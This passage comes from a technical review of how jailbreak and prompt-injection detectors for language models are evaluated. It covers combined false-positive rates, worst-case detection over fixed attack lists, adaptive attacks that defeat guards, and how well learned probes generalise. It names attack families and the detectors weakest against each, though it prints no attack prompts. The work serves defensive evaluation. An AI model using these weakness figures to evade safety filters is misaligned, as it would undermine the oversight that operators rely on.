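Since *L* can't be negative, the first term alone is a lower limit, apart from rounding. It gives about 12% for WildGuard, 10% for Gradient Cuff and GuardReasoner, 9% for the intent version of SelfDefend, 5% for Llama Guard, 3% for GradSafe and 2% for PromptGuard. The true rates are probably close to these values, because a filter that flagged almost no attacks is unlikely to have flagged many harmless prompts.

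The table applies the limits to two combinations, treating *L* as zero.

| | Gradient Cuff alone | Gradient Cuff and GuardReasoner | All nine prompt-side detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average detection rate | 73.1% | at least 80.6% | at least 81.0% |
| Worst-attack detection rate | 29% | at least 29% | at least 29% |
| False positive rate on OR-Bench | about 10% | about 10% to 20% | about 22% to 73% |

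Two of the nine detectors give nearly all the guaranteed benefit. Adding the other seven raises the guaranteed average by less than half a point, but it also raises the false positive rate on OR-Bench to at least 22%. If the false alarms were independent, the rate would be about 54%. They probably overlap more than independent ones would, since several of these detectors are language models that judge the same alarming words. But detectors that flag the same harmless prompts may well catch the same attacks, which would reduce the benefit too.

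OR-Bench is deliberately difficult, so ordinary traffic should trigger fewer false alarms. Even on ordinary traffic, any combination that includes Gradient Cuff at its tested setting has a false positive rate of at least the 8.3% measured on AlpacaEval, or at least 83,000 false alarms per million harmless messages. Like the detection rates, the false positive rates don't carry over from one evaluation to another. *HE-Guardrail* reports 0.2% for GradSafe on 1,000 OR-Bench prompts, compared with about 3% calculated from Wang and colleagues' scores.

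Combining detectors helps little against the attack they catch least often. If the nine detectors' X-Teaming detection rates carried over to one common set of conversations and no two detectors caught the same conversation, together they would catch 40%. A real attacker would do better than this, because X-Teaming revises its messages when they fail. It would produce different conversations against the combined detectors, so even the lower limit of 29% might not hold.

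An operator can keep the combined false positive rate within a budget by making each detector stricter. If the operator doesn't know how much the detectors' false positives overlap, a 1% budget split equally among nine detectors leaves each with about 0.11%. Detection can fall steeply at such low limits, as it did for MTK when the budget dropped from 5% to 1%. Measuring the combined rate directly and adjusting the thresholds together wastes less of the budget, but the detectors still have to share it.

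If two detectors are combined so that an input is flagged only when both flag it, the pair can't produce more false alarms than the one with fewer, but it also can't catch more of an attack than the one that is weaker against it. Combined this way, Gradient Cuff and GuardReasoner would catch at most 4% of X-Teaming attacks.

Detectors at different positions may complement each other better, but the gain can still be small. On the open model ChatGLM3-6B, *GuardrailAgent* reports a detection rate of 93.1% with the input check alone and 93.9% with the output check added. Delay also limits which detectors an operator can combine. Together, Gradient Cuff and GuardReasoner provide almost all the guaranteed benefit in Wang and colleagues' results, but they also add the most delay of the prompt-side detectors.

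## How close does a fixed list of attacks come to the true worst case?

GuardReasoner's worst-attack detection rate of 4% is the lowest of nine, because Wang and colleagues ran nine attacks. Real attackers can use others. If *T* is the set of tested attacks and *A* is the set of all attacks that someone could use within agreed limits, every attack in *T* is also in *A*, so

lowest detection rate over *A* ≤ lowest detection rate over *T*.

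A detector's lowest score across the tested attacks is an upper bound on its robustness. Like the per-request worst case, this score cannot rise as testers add attacks.

The worst case is much harder to measure than the average. Carlini and colleagues explain that a few hundred or a few thousand random inputs are often enough to estimate an average, but finding the exact worst case usually requires an impossibly large search. Random tests also miss rare failures. If a system fails on one random input in a billion, a million tests have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, though an attacker who searches for one may succeed. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because a defence achieves it only if no attack works, so the evidence for it consists of failed attacks.

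*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) argues that a test with a fixed attacker is relevant only to the extent that we would expect the attacker to find a failure if one existed.

### Why thorough testers get lower scores

The table shows the average minimum that companies would report if each tested GuardReasoner with a random selection from Wang and colleagues' nine attacks, calculated from the published rates.

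| Number of attacks tested | Average reported minimum |
|---|---|
| 1 | 72% |
| 3 | 38% |
| 6 | 15% |
| 9 | 4% |

The detector is the same in every row. A developer who wants to report a good worst-case figure therefore has a reason to test few attacks, and one who searches thoroughly for weaknesses can end up with a worse figure than a less careful competitor. The average detection rate doesn't have this problem, since an extra attack can raise it as well as lower it.

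A shared attack list removes this penalty, but some comparisons are possible without one. Suppose detector X has a minimum of 60% over twelve attacks, and detector Y has a minimum of 50% over five of those twelve. X's minimum over the five can't be below 60%, so X has the higher minimum on the attacks they share, provided the false positive limit and attack settings were the same. If Y had the higher minimum, its shorter list might be the only reason.

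But the upper bound from a shared list still isn't the true worst case. The list leaves out the same attacks for every detector, and those attacks may affect some detectors far more than others. Developers can also design detectors to resist the attacks on a public list. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, notes that training on adversarial examples can overfit a defence to the attacks used. A list of attack programs is better than a list of stored prompts because a program can generate new prompts for each detector. Even so, Carlini and colleagues warn that an attack's default settings suit the defences that existed when its designers chose them, and may work poorly against a new one.

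The list also needs agreed limits on what attackers can do. Carlini and colleagues say that an attack outside a defence's stated limits can be useful research but doesn't refute the defence's claim. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, say that two attack success rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable quantities. Otherwise, it is like comparing three-year survival under one medical treatment with two-year survival under another. For jailbreaks, testers have to specify what counts as success, which harmful requests attackers want answered, and what access and resources those attackers have.

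### The same attack at different strengths

Two testers can run an attack with the same name and get very different results. In the study of single attack settings described earlier, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal ran PAIR against Mistral-7B with one, two or three rounds of prompt revision. With PAIR's best prompt template, the attack's success rate rose from 24% to 47% and then 69%.

They measure how unrepresentative the best setting is with

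variant sensitivity = (best success rate − mean success rate) / best success rate.

The value is 0 if all settings work equally well and close to 1 if only one works. It was 0.43 for PAIR on Mistral-7B and between 0.80 and 0.86 for the encoding attack on the three models tested. Changing one of the encoding attack's settings by a single step could reduce its success rate from 28% to zero. A tester who picks a poor setting may therefore conclude that a whole attack family is harmless.

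Extra attempts help even an attack that doesn't learn from its failures. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* gives the formula for *K* independent attempts that each succeed with probability *p*:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷ.

If *p* is 1%, the chance is about 60% after 90 attempts.

The paper also reports that changing the allowed effort reversed the ranking of two attacks on Vicuna-7B. A rewriting attack, allowed up to 25 answers per request, succeeded on 64% of requests. DeepInception, a nested-fiction attack, was allowed one answer per request and succeeded on 32%. When each was allowed up to five answers, the rewriting attack's success rate fell to 16% and DeepInception's rose to 66%. The number of answers may not fully explain the reversal, because the rewriting attack also went from five starting points to one.

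The choice of judge can have an even larger effect. The same paper tested eight attacks on three models with 50 harmful requests, and used three procedures to decide which answers were harmful. The table shows the strongest attack on each model.

| Judge | Llama 2 | Vicuna | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 92% (foreign languages) | 100% (foreign languages and AutoDAN) | 100% (rewriting) |
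| Trained classifier | 60% (PAIR) | 80% (foreign languages) | 58% (foreign languages) |
| Qwen3 with detailed criteria | 30% (nested fiction) | 100% (persuasive rewording) | 50% (nested fiction) |

Over all three models, the foreign-language attack succeeded in 96.0% of cases when the judge looked only for refusal phrases, but in 2.7% when Qwen3 judged the answers, which moved it from the most successful attack to the least. Many of the supposed successes were just translations of the request. A manual check of 50 selected Vicuna answers found 31 such translations. The experiment was not repeated in full, and the paper doesn't claim that its differences are statistically significant, but this drop is far too large to be a sampling accident. The choice of judge therefore affects which missed attacks seem to matter.

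### One guard under two attack families

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B, separately and together. One was a guard model, an 8-billion-parameter classifier that checks the prompt and the answer. On 100 harmful requests, the guard blocked 98% in plain form, 98% with an optimised suffix, and 96% of the readable prompts produced by a genetic search, which improves prompts over many generations. A tester who used only these prompts would have reported a worst-attack detection rate of 96%.

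Alotaibi and Ahmed then tried an attack in which a language model rewrites its own prompts. The table shows attack success rates for some of the safeguards, from three runs over the 100 requests.

| | Genetic search | Model-written prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates tried per request (median) | 720 | 24 |
| No safeguard | 74% | 22% |
| Perplexity-type filter | 72% | 24% |
| Perturbation check | 65% | 19% |
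| Guard model | 3% | 19% |

The model-written attack tried one thirtieth as many candidates as the genetic search. It did much worse against the undefended model and the other six safeguards, but about six times better against the guard. Its smaller budget can't explain the better result against the guard. Every success had to get past the guard, so the guard's detection rate for this attack was at most 81%, at least 15 percentage points below the earlier minimum. Nobody knows how much higher the attack's success rate would be with 720 candidates per request.

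The guard seems to have contributed little. Alotaibi and Ahmed note in its defense that 81% of the model-written attempts still failed, but 78% failed with no safeguard. The comparison may somewhat understate the guard's effect, because searches against a safeguard started from prompts already found by searching against the undefended model.

The two attacks also mostly succeeded on different requests. Of the 300 combinations of request and run, 55 got past the guard only with the model-written attack, 6 only with the genetic search, and 3 with both. An attacker who could try both would have succeeded on 21% of them.

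A low success rate may only mean that the attack's search was poor. When Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the genetic search directly against undefended Llama 2, it succeeded on about 15% of requests. But prompts the search had found while attacking Llama 2 behind a perturbation check worked on 42% of requests when sent to the undefended model.

Weak attacks can also make a detector look good. A detector that reads the model's internal states blocked none of the genetic search's prompts on Vicuna but 48% on Llama 2. Alotaibi and Ahmed don't count the 48% as a success for the detector, because those prompts were for requests where the search had found no way past the detector within the budget.

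*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes a check for weak attacks on image classifiers. The tester builds a deliberately vulnerable version of the defence and runs the same attack on it. If the attack fails on this version, its failure against the real defence is poor evidence of robustness. A tester could do the same with a jailbreak detector.

### Sampling error in the lowest rate

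The upper-bound argument applies to true detection rates, but testers have only estimates. Suppose a detector's true detection rate is 90% on each of ten attacks, and a tester runs 100 prompts per attack. By chance, some observed rates will be above 90% and others below. If the results are independent, the lowest observed rate averages about 85%. With 50 attacks it averages about 83%, and with ten attacks but 1,000 prompts for each, about 88.5%.

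Sampling error tends to make the lowest reported detection rate too low, while missing attacks make it too high. More prompts reduce the sampling error but don't reveal the missing attacks. The downward bias is small when the detector does much worse on one attack than on the rest, as GuardReasoner does on X-Teaming. When several attacks have similar detection rates, the tester can avoid the bias by finding the attack with the lowest rate on half of the requests and measuring its detection rate on the other half.

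Confidence intervals also have to account for the number of attacks. A 95% interval misses the true value about one time in twenty, so with ten independent intervals, the chance that at least one misses is about 40%. The simplest correction divides the permitted 5% error equally among the attacks. With ten attacks, each gets a 99.5% interval, and the chance that all ten contain their true values is at least 95%. This holds even if the attacks' results are correlated because they use the same requests.

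If *L*ⱼ and *U*ⱼ are the corrected limits for attack *j*, then with at least 95% confidence

lowest *L*ⱼ ≤ true minimum over the tested attacks ≤ lowest *U*ⱼ.

Suppose the lowest observed rate among the ten attacks is 85 out of 100. Wilson's formula, a standard method for proportions, gives an ordinary 95% interval of 77% to 91%. The corrected interval is 72% to 92%. If every attack has 100 prompts, this is also the interval for the true minimum.

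A detector that misses nothing in a test may still have a miss rate above zero. If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance of no misses in *N* independent prompts is (1 − *p*)ᴺ. Setting this to 5% gives the rule of three:

upper 95% limit on the miss rate ≈ 3/*N*.

After 100 prompts without a miss, the true miss rate could still be 3%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 prompts without a miss. If ten attacks all produce no misses, the upper limit on each attack's miss rate, corrected for testing ten attacks, is about 5.3/*N*, where *N* is the number of prompts per attack. With 100 prompts per attack, that limit is 5.3%.

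Alotaibi and Ahmed's full set of seven safeguards stopped all 300 attempts by the genetic search on Llama 2. If those attempts were independent, the rule of three would put the true success rate below 1%, but they were three runs over the same 100 requests. Treating them as 100 attempts gives a limit of 3%. Alotaibi and Ahmed rightly describe the result as no success found within the search budget, not as a measured success rate of zero. The same system also refused all 500 harmless prompts in their tests, so the result doesn't show that it can tell attacks from harmless prompts.

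Attacks that search at random can also give different results from run to run. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the genetic search three times against undefended Vicuna and compared which requests succeeded. The correlation between runs averaged only 0.62. Testing more requests doesn't measure this variation, so testers also need to repeat the attack.

### Attackers who know the detector

A fixed set of prompts can't represent an adaptive attacker, who changes the attack in response to the detector. Carlini and colleagues consider resistance to non-adaptive attacks necessary but nowhere near sufficient. They advise testers to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. The defender may keep a small secret, such as a fresh random number, but the secret must be easy to replace and impossible to extract with queries.

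Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* that GradSafe's detection rate in an adaptive test fell to 12% on Llama 2 and zero on Vicuna.

Their own detector, MTK, still caught 76% and 85% in a test using an adaptive attack designed for it. But an adaptive attack isn't always the strongest one. Tehabsim and colleagues found that MTK caught only 11.4% of an ordinary suffix attack on Llama 2 at a false positive rate of 5.4%. The studies used different prompts, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a tester who had run only the adaptive attack could have missed a serious weakness. According to *EvalSafetyGap*, attacks kept out of development show whether a defence generalises within a stated range, while a new attack on the defended system shows whether the defence has changed where the system is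 vulnerable.

Adaptation also makes it hard to predict how well several safeguards will work together. Leaving out the guard, Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked the other six safeguards on Vicuna separately and found that all six failed on the same 47% of requests. When they attacked the six as one system, the attack succeeded on 57%. The combination still did better than the strongest single safeguard, which failed on 65%, but the improvement was less than half of what the separate attacks had predicted. None of the four pairs they tested did better than its stronger member alone.

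Chance may explain part of the gap, because a request had to succeed in six separate random searches to count towards the 47%, but in only one to count towards the 57%. Even so, an operator who multiplies or intersects separate test results will probably expect too much protection, and may also expect too few false refusals. With all seven safeguards, the system refused 83% of matched harmless prompts, compared with the 60% implied by the separate results.

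### What Tramèr's theorem shows about detection claims

Research on altered images gives another reason to doubt high detection rates measured on a fixed list of attacks. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) studies classifiers that can reject an image instead of labelling it. Such a classifier is robust on an image *x* up to distance ε if it labels *x* correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within ε of *x*.

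Rejecting an altered image looks easier than naming what it shows. Tramèr proves that it is easier by at most a factor of two in distance, if computing time doesn't matter. A detector that is robust up to ε can be turned into a classifier that never rejects and is robust up to ε/2:

1. Run the detector on the altered image *y*. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects *y*, search all images within ε/2 of *y* for one that the detector doesn't reject.
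3. Use the label of the image found, or a random label if there is none.

To see why this works, suppose *y* is within ε/2 of the original image *x*. The search in the second step must find at least one image, because *x* is within range and the detector doesn't reject it. Let *z* be the image found. By the triangle inequality, which says that a detour is never shorter than the direct route,

distance(*x*, *z*) ≤ distance(*x*, *y*) + distance(*y*, *z*) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε.

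The detector is robust up to ε and didn't reject *z*, so it must have labelled *z* correctly. The same argument applies when the detector labels *y* immediately.

Conversely, a classifier robust up to ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust up to ε by rejecting any image that has a differently labelled image within ε/2. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

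The search makes the new classifier far too slow to use. But the classifier needs no more training data than the detector, and Tramèr argues that data seems to limit robustness more than computing power does. An implausibly good result for a detector therefore implies an implausibly good result for a classifier. This is a reason to doubt the detector's result, but it doesn't prove the result wrong, since slow classifiers might be more robust than fast ones.

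Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors. For twelve, the reported results implied a classifier far more robust than the best known at the time. One paper reported 75% robust accuracy for its detector against alterations up to size 2.9. By the theorem, this implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy up to size 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. Tramèr says a main reason is that most of the papers tested fixed attacks but drew conclusions about all attacks. The theorem's prediction was close for two defences with mathematically guaranteed results, a detector with 37% robust accuracy at one distance and a classifier with 39% at half that distance.

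The theorem applies to jailbreak detectors only by analogy. It requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality and attacks that stay within a fixed distance of the original. A jailbreak can wrap a short request in pages of fiction, which may put it very far from the original by any count of changed characters. Changing a single word can also make a harmful request harmless. Similarity of meaning would be a better measure, but there is no agreed way to define it as a distance that fits the theorem. Tramèr points out that the proof fails for image patches, because their usual measure of size doesn't obey the triangle inequality.

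The task also differs. Tramèr's detector can either label an input or reject it, but a jailbreak detector's two labels already include flagging the prompt, so there is no separate, easier task of rejection to compare with classification. Tramèr's approach of asking what else a claim would imply still applies. A detector that caught every disguise of a harmful request would have to recognise that request in any wording, language or format, and a high score on ten attacks is weak evidence of that ability.

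### Attacks that don't work or that nobody would use

A detector's minimum score can also be too pessimistic. One strange attack can determine it, even if that attack rarely draws a harmful answer or costs more than any real attacker would spend. For example, PromptGuard scored zero on the Bengali requests, which rarely drew a harmful answer. A developer who lowers the threshold to catch such an attack may flag many more harmless messages while preventing very little harm.

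One answer is to measure how often an attack both evades the detector and draws a harmful answer. Zhang and colleagues call this the evasion attack success rate and calculate it as

attack success rate without regard to detection × (1 − detection rate).

This product has the flaw described earlier, because it ignores any link between detection and success. Suppose 50 of 100 attack prompts would draw a harmful answer and the detector flags 50 of the 100. The product is 25%, but the true figure is zero if the detector flags exactly the prompts that would have worked, and 50% if it flags exactly the ones that would have failed.

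In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests on Llama 2, a detector that reads internal states blocked 514 of 800 attack prompts, but hardly any of those would have succeeded. A check for unusual tokens blocked only 295, including many that would have succeeded.

An attack with a low success rate still belongs in the results. The rate may be low because the search was weak, as in the direct attack on Llama 2, or because the current model resists an attack that would work on its replacement. Testers can reasonably exclude attacks outside the agreed limits from the minimum, but they have to set those limits before they see the results. Otherwise, they can exclude any attack against which the detector performs badly.

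Testers don't have to exclude attacks that take many queries. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* recommends plotting attack success against the number of attempts. Testers can plot a detector's lowest score across the attacks in the same way, for attackers limited to 10, 100 or 1,000 queries per request. An operator who suspends accounts after a few flags can then use the score for a low query limit, while an operator whose detector is publicly available needs the score for a high one.

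## Do learned detectors catch attacks they were not trained on?

A learned detector is a classifier trained on labelled examples of attacks and harmless inputs. Its designers don't have to decide in advance which property of an attack it should look for, so it could in principle learn whatever all attacks have in common. But in Wang and colleagues' comparison, the learned detector GuardReasoner caught at least 93% of each of five attacks and only 4% of another. How well such a detector handles a new attack depends on what it learned from earlier ones, and the most common way of testing learned detectors can't show that.

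The simplest kind is a linear probe. It takes the activations, which are the numbers *x*₁ to *x*ₙ that a language model computes while processing a prompt, and turns them into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ))).

Training adjusts the weights *w* and the constant *b* until the attacks in the training data score close to 1 and the harmless prompts score close to 0. Larger detectors are trained the same way, except that training adjusts billions of numbers inside a language model. The detector can learn any pattern that separates the two groups. If every attack in the training data is long and every harmless prompt is short, a detector that measures only length classifies all of them correctly.

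Testers usually shuffle all their examples, train the detector on about 80% and test it on the rest. Five-fold cross-validation repeats this five times so that each example is used for testing once. Suppose one attack is a fixed template, and the data contains 1,000 copies of it with different harmful requests inserted. A random split puts about 800 copies in training and 200 in testing, and the detector can recognise all 200 by the template's wording. This is a fair test of whether the detector catches attackers who paste in known prompts, but it provides almost no evidence about whether it would catch a new template.

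Stricter splits keep a whole group of examples out of the training data.

| What testers hold out | What is new in the test | What the training data may still share with it |
|---|---|---|
| A dataset | The prompts of one source, with their format and style | The same kinds of attack from other sources |
| An attack family | Every prompt that works in a certain way | The harmful requests and the formatting |
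| A later time period | Whatever first appears after the cut-off date | Old attacks that people still use |

Testers also have to choose the threshold without using the held-out examples. Otherwise they set it with information that an operator facing a new attack wouldn't have.

### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much a random split overstates a linear probe's performance. The study used 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The prompts include jailbreaks, plain harmful requests, attempts to extract a secret password, and prompt injections hidden in emails or software tool output, so the results cover more than jailbreaks. Fomin merged two closely related datasets, leaving 17, then trained the probe on all but one and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each dataset.

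| Model that supplies the activations | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, dataset held out | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

The differences are as published, although subtracting the rounded AUCs in the last row gives 16.9 points. Each held-out AUC pools the scores from all 17 tests, each of which used a separately trained probe. Some of the fall may therefore come from differences in how the probes' scores are spread between 0 and 1, rather than from a failure to rank attacks above harmless prompts within one dataset.

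The results for single datasets don't have this complication. Six of the datasets come with an official test set, so Fomin could compare the probe's accuracy on new prompts from the source it was trained on with its accuracy on a source it was not trained on. These figures are for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Dataset | Accuracy, source in training data | Accuracy, source held out |
|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav (jailbreaks, hijacked instructions and harmless prompts) | 94.5% | 69.1% |
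| Mosscap (password extraction) | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Qualifire (jailbreaks, role-play and harmless prompts) | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron (harmless emails) | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Deepset (instruction overrides and harmless prompts) | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard (manipulated context and harmless prompts) | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The gap ranges from 1.2 to 25.4 points. The two columns use different samples of each dataset, which could explain a gap of one or two points but not gaps of 17 points or more. Unfamiliar harmless text also causes false positives. The probe flagged 17.4% of the Enron emails when its training data included none of them.

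Over all 17 held-out datasets, the Llama probe classified 81.8% of prompts correctly. That figure includes many harmless prompts as well as attacks. On the six datasets that contain only attacks, the detection rate averaged 73.2%, and the lowest was 42.8% on HarmBench, which consists of harmful requests without a jailbreak around them. The lowest result on a jailbreak dataset was 55.8%, on a multilingual collection.

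The lowest accuracy also varies much more than the average. Fomin tried taking activations from seven combinations of model layer and token position. Average accuracy ranged from 71.6% to 82.3%, while the lowest accuracy on any dataset made up mostly or wholly of attacks ranged from 7.4% to 44.8%. Moving from layer 27 to layer 25 lowered the average by eight points but the minimum by 31, because accuracy on one set of hidden injections fell from 59.9% to 14.2%. Changing the model can also cause a large shift on a single dataset. The detection rate on InjecAgent, a set of injections in tool output, was 98.9% with Llama-3.1-8B and 0% with Qwen-3.5-2B.

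Holding out one dataset can still be too lenient a test if the training data contains a similar one. When Fomin held out both collections of plain harmful requests together, accuracy on them fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. The same step made almost no difference for jailbreaks (70.8% against 69.8%). That category had only two datasets, one of role-play and similar tricks and one multilingual, and training on one probably hadn't helped much in detecting the other.

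### Dataset shortcuts

A dataset shortcut is a pattern that identifies where a prompt came from but not what it asks for. Shortcuts work in this benchmark because most of its datasets are either all malicious or all harmless, so a detector can predict the label by recognising the source. The source is easy to recognise, since a second classifier that Fomin trained to name the dataset from the same activations was right 89.1% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing.

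To count shortcuts, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites activations as a very long list of features of which only a few are active at once. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one recognisable concept. The test for a shortcut is how far a feature's weight in the detector depends on any single dataset. For feature *j*,

retention = the smallest value, over all datasets *i*, of *w*ⱼ without dataset *i* / *w*ⱼ with all datasets.

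If a feature's weight is 4 in the full detector and drops to 1 when one dataset is missing, its retention is 0.25. Fomin counted features with retention of 0.5 or less as shortcuts. By that rule, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights were shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B (28%) and 22 of 50 on Gemma-3-27B (44%). The other two models had no suitable autoencoder, so the range of 28% to 44% comes from two models. The share also depends heavily on the cut-off, and on Llama it is 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% with 0.7.

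Fomin doesn't claim that shortcuts cause the gap between the two kinds of test, and one experiment is evidence against the simple version of that explanation. Removing all 14 shortcut features changed the mean AUC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carry the same information. The all-malicious and all-harmless datasets don't account for the whole gap either. On five datasets that mix malicious and harmless prompts, accuracy was still 12.5 points lower when the dataset was held out.

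Seven standard remedies, such as giving small datasets more weight in training, changed average accuracy by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. The worst of them removed the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset. Although its average effect was small, detection rose by 21.4 points on a set of email injections and fell by 34.4 points on InjecAgent. Removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. The directions that identify a dataset therefore seem to overlap with those that identify an attack, so a developer can't simply remove the dataset directions without affecting attack detection.

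A probe tested on unfamiliar data can still beat a finished product. Fomin adjusted the probe's threshold to match the false positive rates of two Meta classifiers. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the published rates.

| | PromptGuard 2 | Probe | Llama Guard 3 | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 0.4% | 0.4% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Plain harmful requests | 36.7% | 45.8% | 97.4% | 63.9% |
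| Jailbreaks | 48.5% | 20.4% | 28.9% | 55.6% |
| Hidden injections | 37.3% | 20.5% | 27.4% | 60.4% |
| Password extraction | 100.0% | 11.5% | 15.2% | 54.1% |
| Average | 55.6% | 24.6% | 42.2% | 58.5% |
| Lowest | 36.7% | 11.5% | 15.2% | 54.1% |

The probe's minimum is far better than that of Meta's detector at 3.0% but far worse at 0.4%. The comparison isn't quite even, because Fomin could keep a dataset out of the probe's training but not out of Meta's.

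### Testing finished detectors on new prompts

Someone who downloads a finished detector usually can't hold a dataset out of training, because training is over and the data may be secret. They can test the detector on newly written prompts instead. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten openly available guard models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 written for the study. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, at 85.3%, but classified only 33.8% of the new prompts correctly.

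Young describes this as a gap of 57.2 points, which doesn't match the two figures, since 85.3 minus 33.8 is 51.5. The 57.2 points are the distance from the model's accuracy on the public prompts alone, 91.0%. The overall figure pools both sets:

(1,300 × 91.0% + 145 × 33.8%) / 1,445 = 85.3%.

The two sets also differ in how many harmless prompts they contain, about 500 of the 1,300 public prompts but only ten of the new ones. A detector that lets nearly everything through would do badly on the new set for that reason alone. Qwen3Guard blocked 82.0% of all 935 harmful prompts. Based on the published totals, it must have caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts and between 29% and 36% of the harmful new ones, depending on how it handled the ten harmless ones. The different share of harmless prompts therefore doesn't explain the fall, which is also much larger than the 8.2-point margin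 of error that Young gives for the new set.

The models did worst on a category of 28 prompts that presented a harmful request as ordinary business, getting 96.8% of the verdicts wrong. LlamaGuard-3-1B did best, with seven correct (25%). The published rates imply that the other models together gave at most two correct verdicts, so Qwen3Guard, whose overall accuracy was 85.3%, was right on at most 7% of this category.

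The cause of the fall is less clear. The guard models' training data may have included the public prompts or close copies of them, but Young accepts that the results can't prove this. The new prompts also differ from the public ones. Many use professional framing that Young expected to work, so they are a deliberately hard sample and don't represent new attacks in general. Some labels are also debatable. An illustration in the paper gives, as an example of a new attack, a question about which security mechanisms protect against social engineering, which a detector could reasonably let through. The annotators agreed closely on the labels, but this doesn't settle what a detector should block.

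Young recommends judging guard models mainly by how well they generalise. For the worst case, the measure that matters is accuracy on new attacks, at a false positive rate the operator can accept. The size of the drop in accuracy would be a poor measure, because a detector that guessed at random would show no drop. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest drop, from 56.2% to 49.7%, but it correctly allowed only 66% of harmless prompts.

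### Retraining as attacks change

Splitting the data by date comes closest to real use, where a detector has always learned from earlier attacks. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts for *JailbreaksOverTime*, dated from February to December 2023. Most of the jailbreaks are simulated traffic. For each day, the researchers drew ten templates from 76 that users had shared and voted on on a public website, favouring those that were popular or gaining votes, and inserted a different harmful request into each.

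A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. The later months still contain old templates, so a split by date averages over old and new attacks, and the miss rate on new attacks alone may be much higher. For example, if 90% of later jailbreaks reused templates from the training data and the detector caught all of them, it could miss half of the rest and still have an overall miss rate of 5%.

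Piet and colleagues then retrained the detector every week without any further human labelling:

1. Train a detector on the first month, with labels from people.
2. Let this detector label the following week's prompts.
3. Add those prompts to the training data as if the labels were correct, and train again.
4. Repeat the second and third steps each week.

At a false positive rate of 0.1%, this detector caught 99.7% of jailbreaks over the whole period. Without retraining, it caught 95.8%, plus or minus two percentage points. Retraining it each week with correct labels also gave 99.7%, so human labels would not have improved the detection rate here.

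This works as long as each week's jailbreaks resemble the previous ones enough for the old detector to label them correctly. Any attack it misses goes into the training data as a harmless prompt. The method did much worse when it started from one week of human labels and retrained only once a month. It then caught 95.6% of attacks at a false positive rate of 0.3%, about the same as a detector that was never retrained (95.5%). Retraining on correct labels raised that to 99.8%.

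The harder test used two automated attacks absent from the data: optimised but readable AutoDAN prompts, and GCG suffixes. The table also includes a second method, which Piet and colleagues call active monitoring. The first column shows results at a false positive rate of 1%.

| | Jailbreaks in the dataset | AutoDAN | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector retrained weekly | 99.8% | 9% | 12% |
| Active monitoring | 81.5% | 40% | 59% |

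An operator who saw only the first column would choose the retrained detector without hesitation. Its lowest rate is 9%.

Active monitoring detects jailbreaks by their effect rather than their appearance, so it needs no training. It starts with prompts that have drawn a harmful answer. A language model separates the harmful request from the text around it, and the monitor puts ten other harmful requests in its place. If the answers then cover at least five different kinds of harm, the surrounding text works as a general jailbreak. The separation step often fails when part of the prompt is gibberish, and this failure accounts for most of the unseen attacks the monitor missed. The method also misses jailbreaks written for one particular request.

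If an operator flags whatever either method flags, the combination detects 40% to 49% of AutoDAN attacks and 59% to 71% of GCG attacks. But the monitor can only act after the model has answered, so Piet and colleagues propose it mainly for alerting analysts to new attacks. The analysts can add examples to the training data, and the detector can learn from them in weekly retraining. That would shorten the time a new attack works, but it wouldn't stop the first uses. The whole study assumes single prompts and attackers who don't adapt to the detector.

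### Training without any jailbreaks

If detectors overfit to the jailbreak templates in their training data, one solution is to train them without any jailbreaks. In *Alert*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a detector only on harmless prompts and plain harmful requests, then tested it on harmful requests that an attack had turned into jailbreaks. This can work if the model's activations still reflect the harmful request after the attack has disguised it.

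Lin and colleagues looked for the layer where this signal is strongest and chose the fourth. Inside each layer, the model computes two lists of numbers and multiplies them entry by entry. Most detectors of this type use only the products, which can hide large values. For example, if an entry is 5 in one list and 0.01 in the other, the product is only 0.05. *Alert* therefore uses a separate classifier for each list and averages their results. It also gives less weight to tokens whose activations are unlike those of ordinary prompts, so that the odd text in a jailbreak has less influence on the score.

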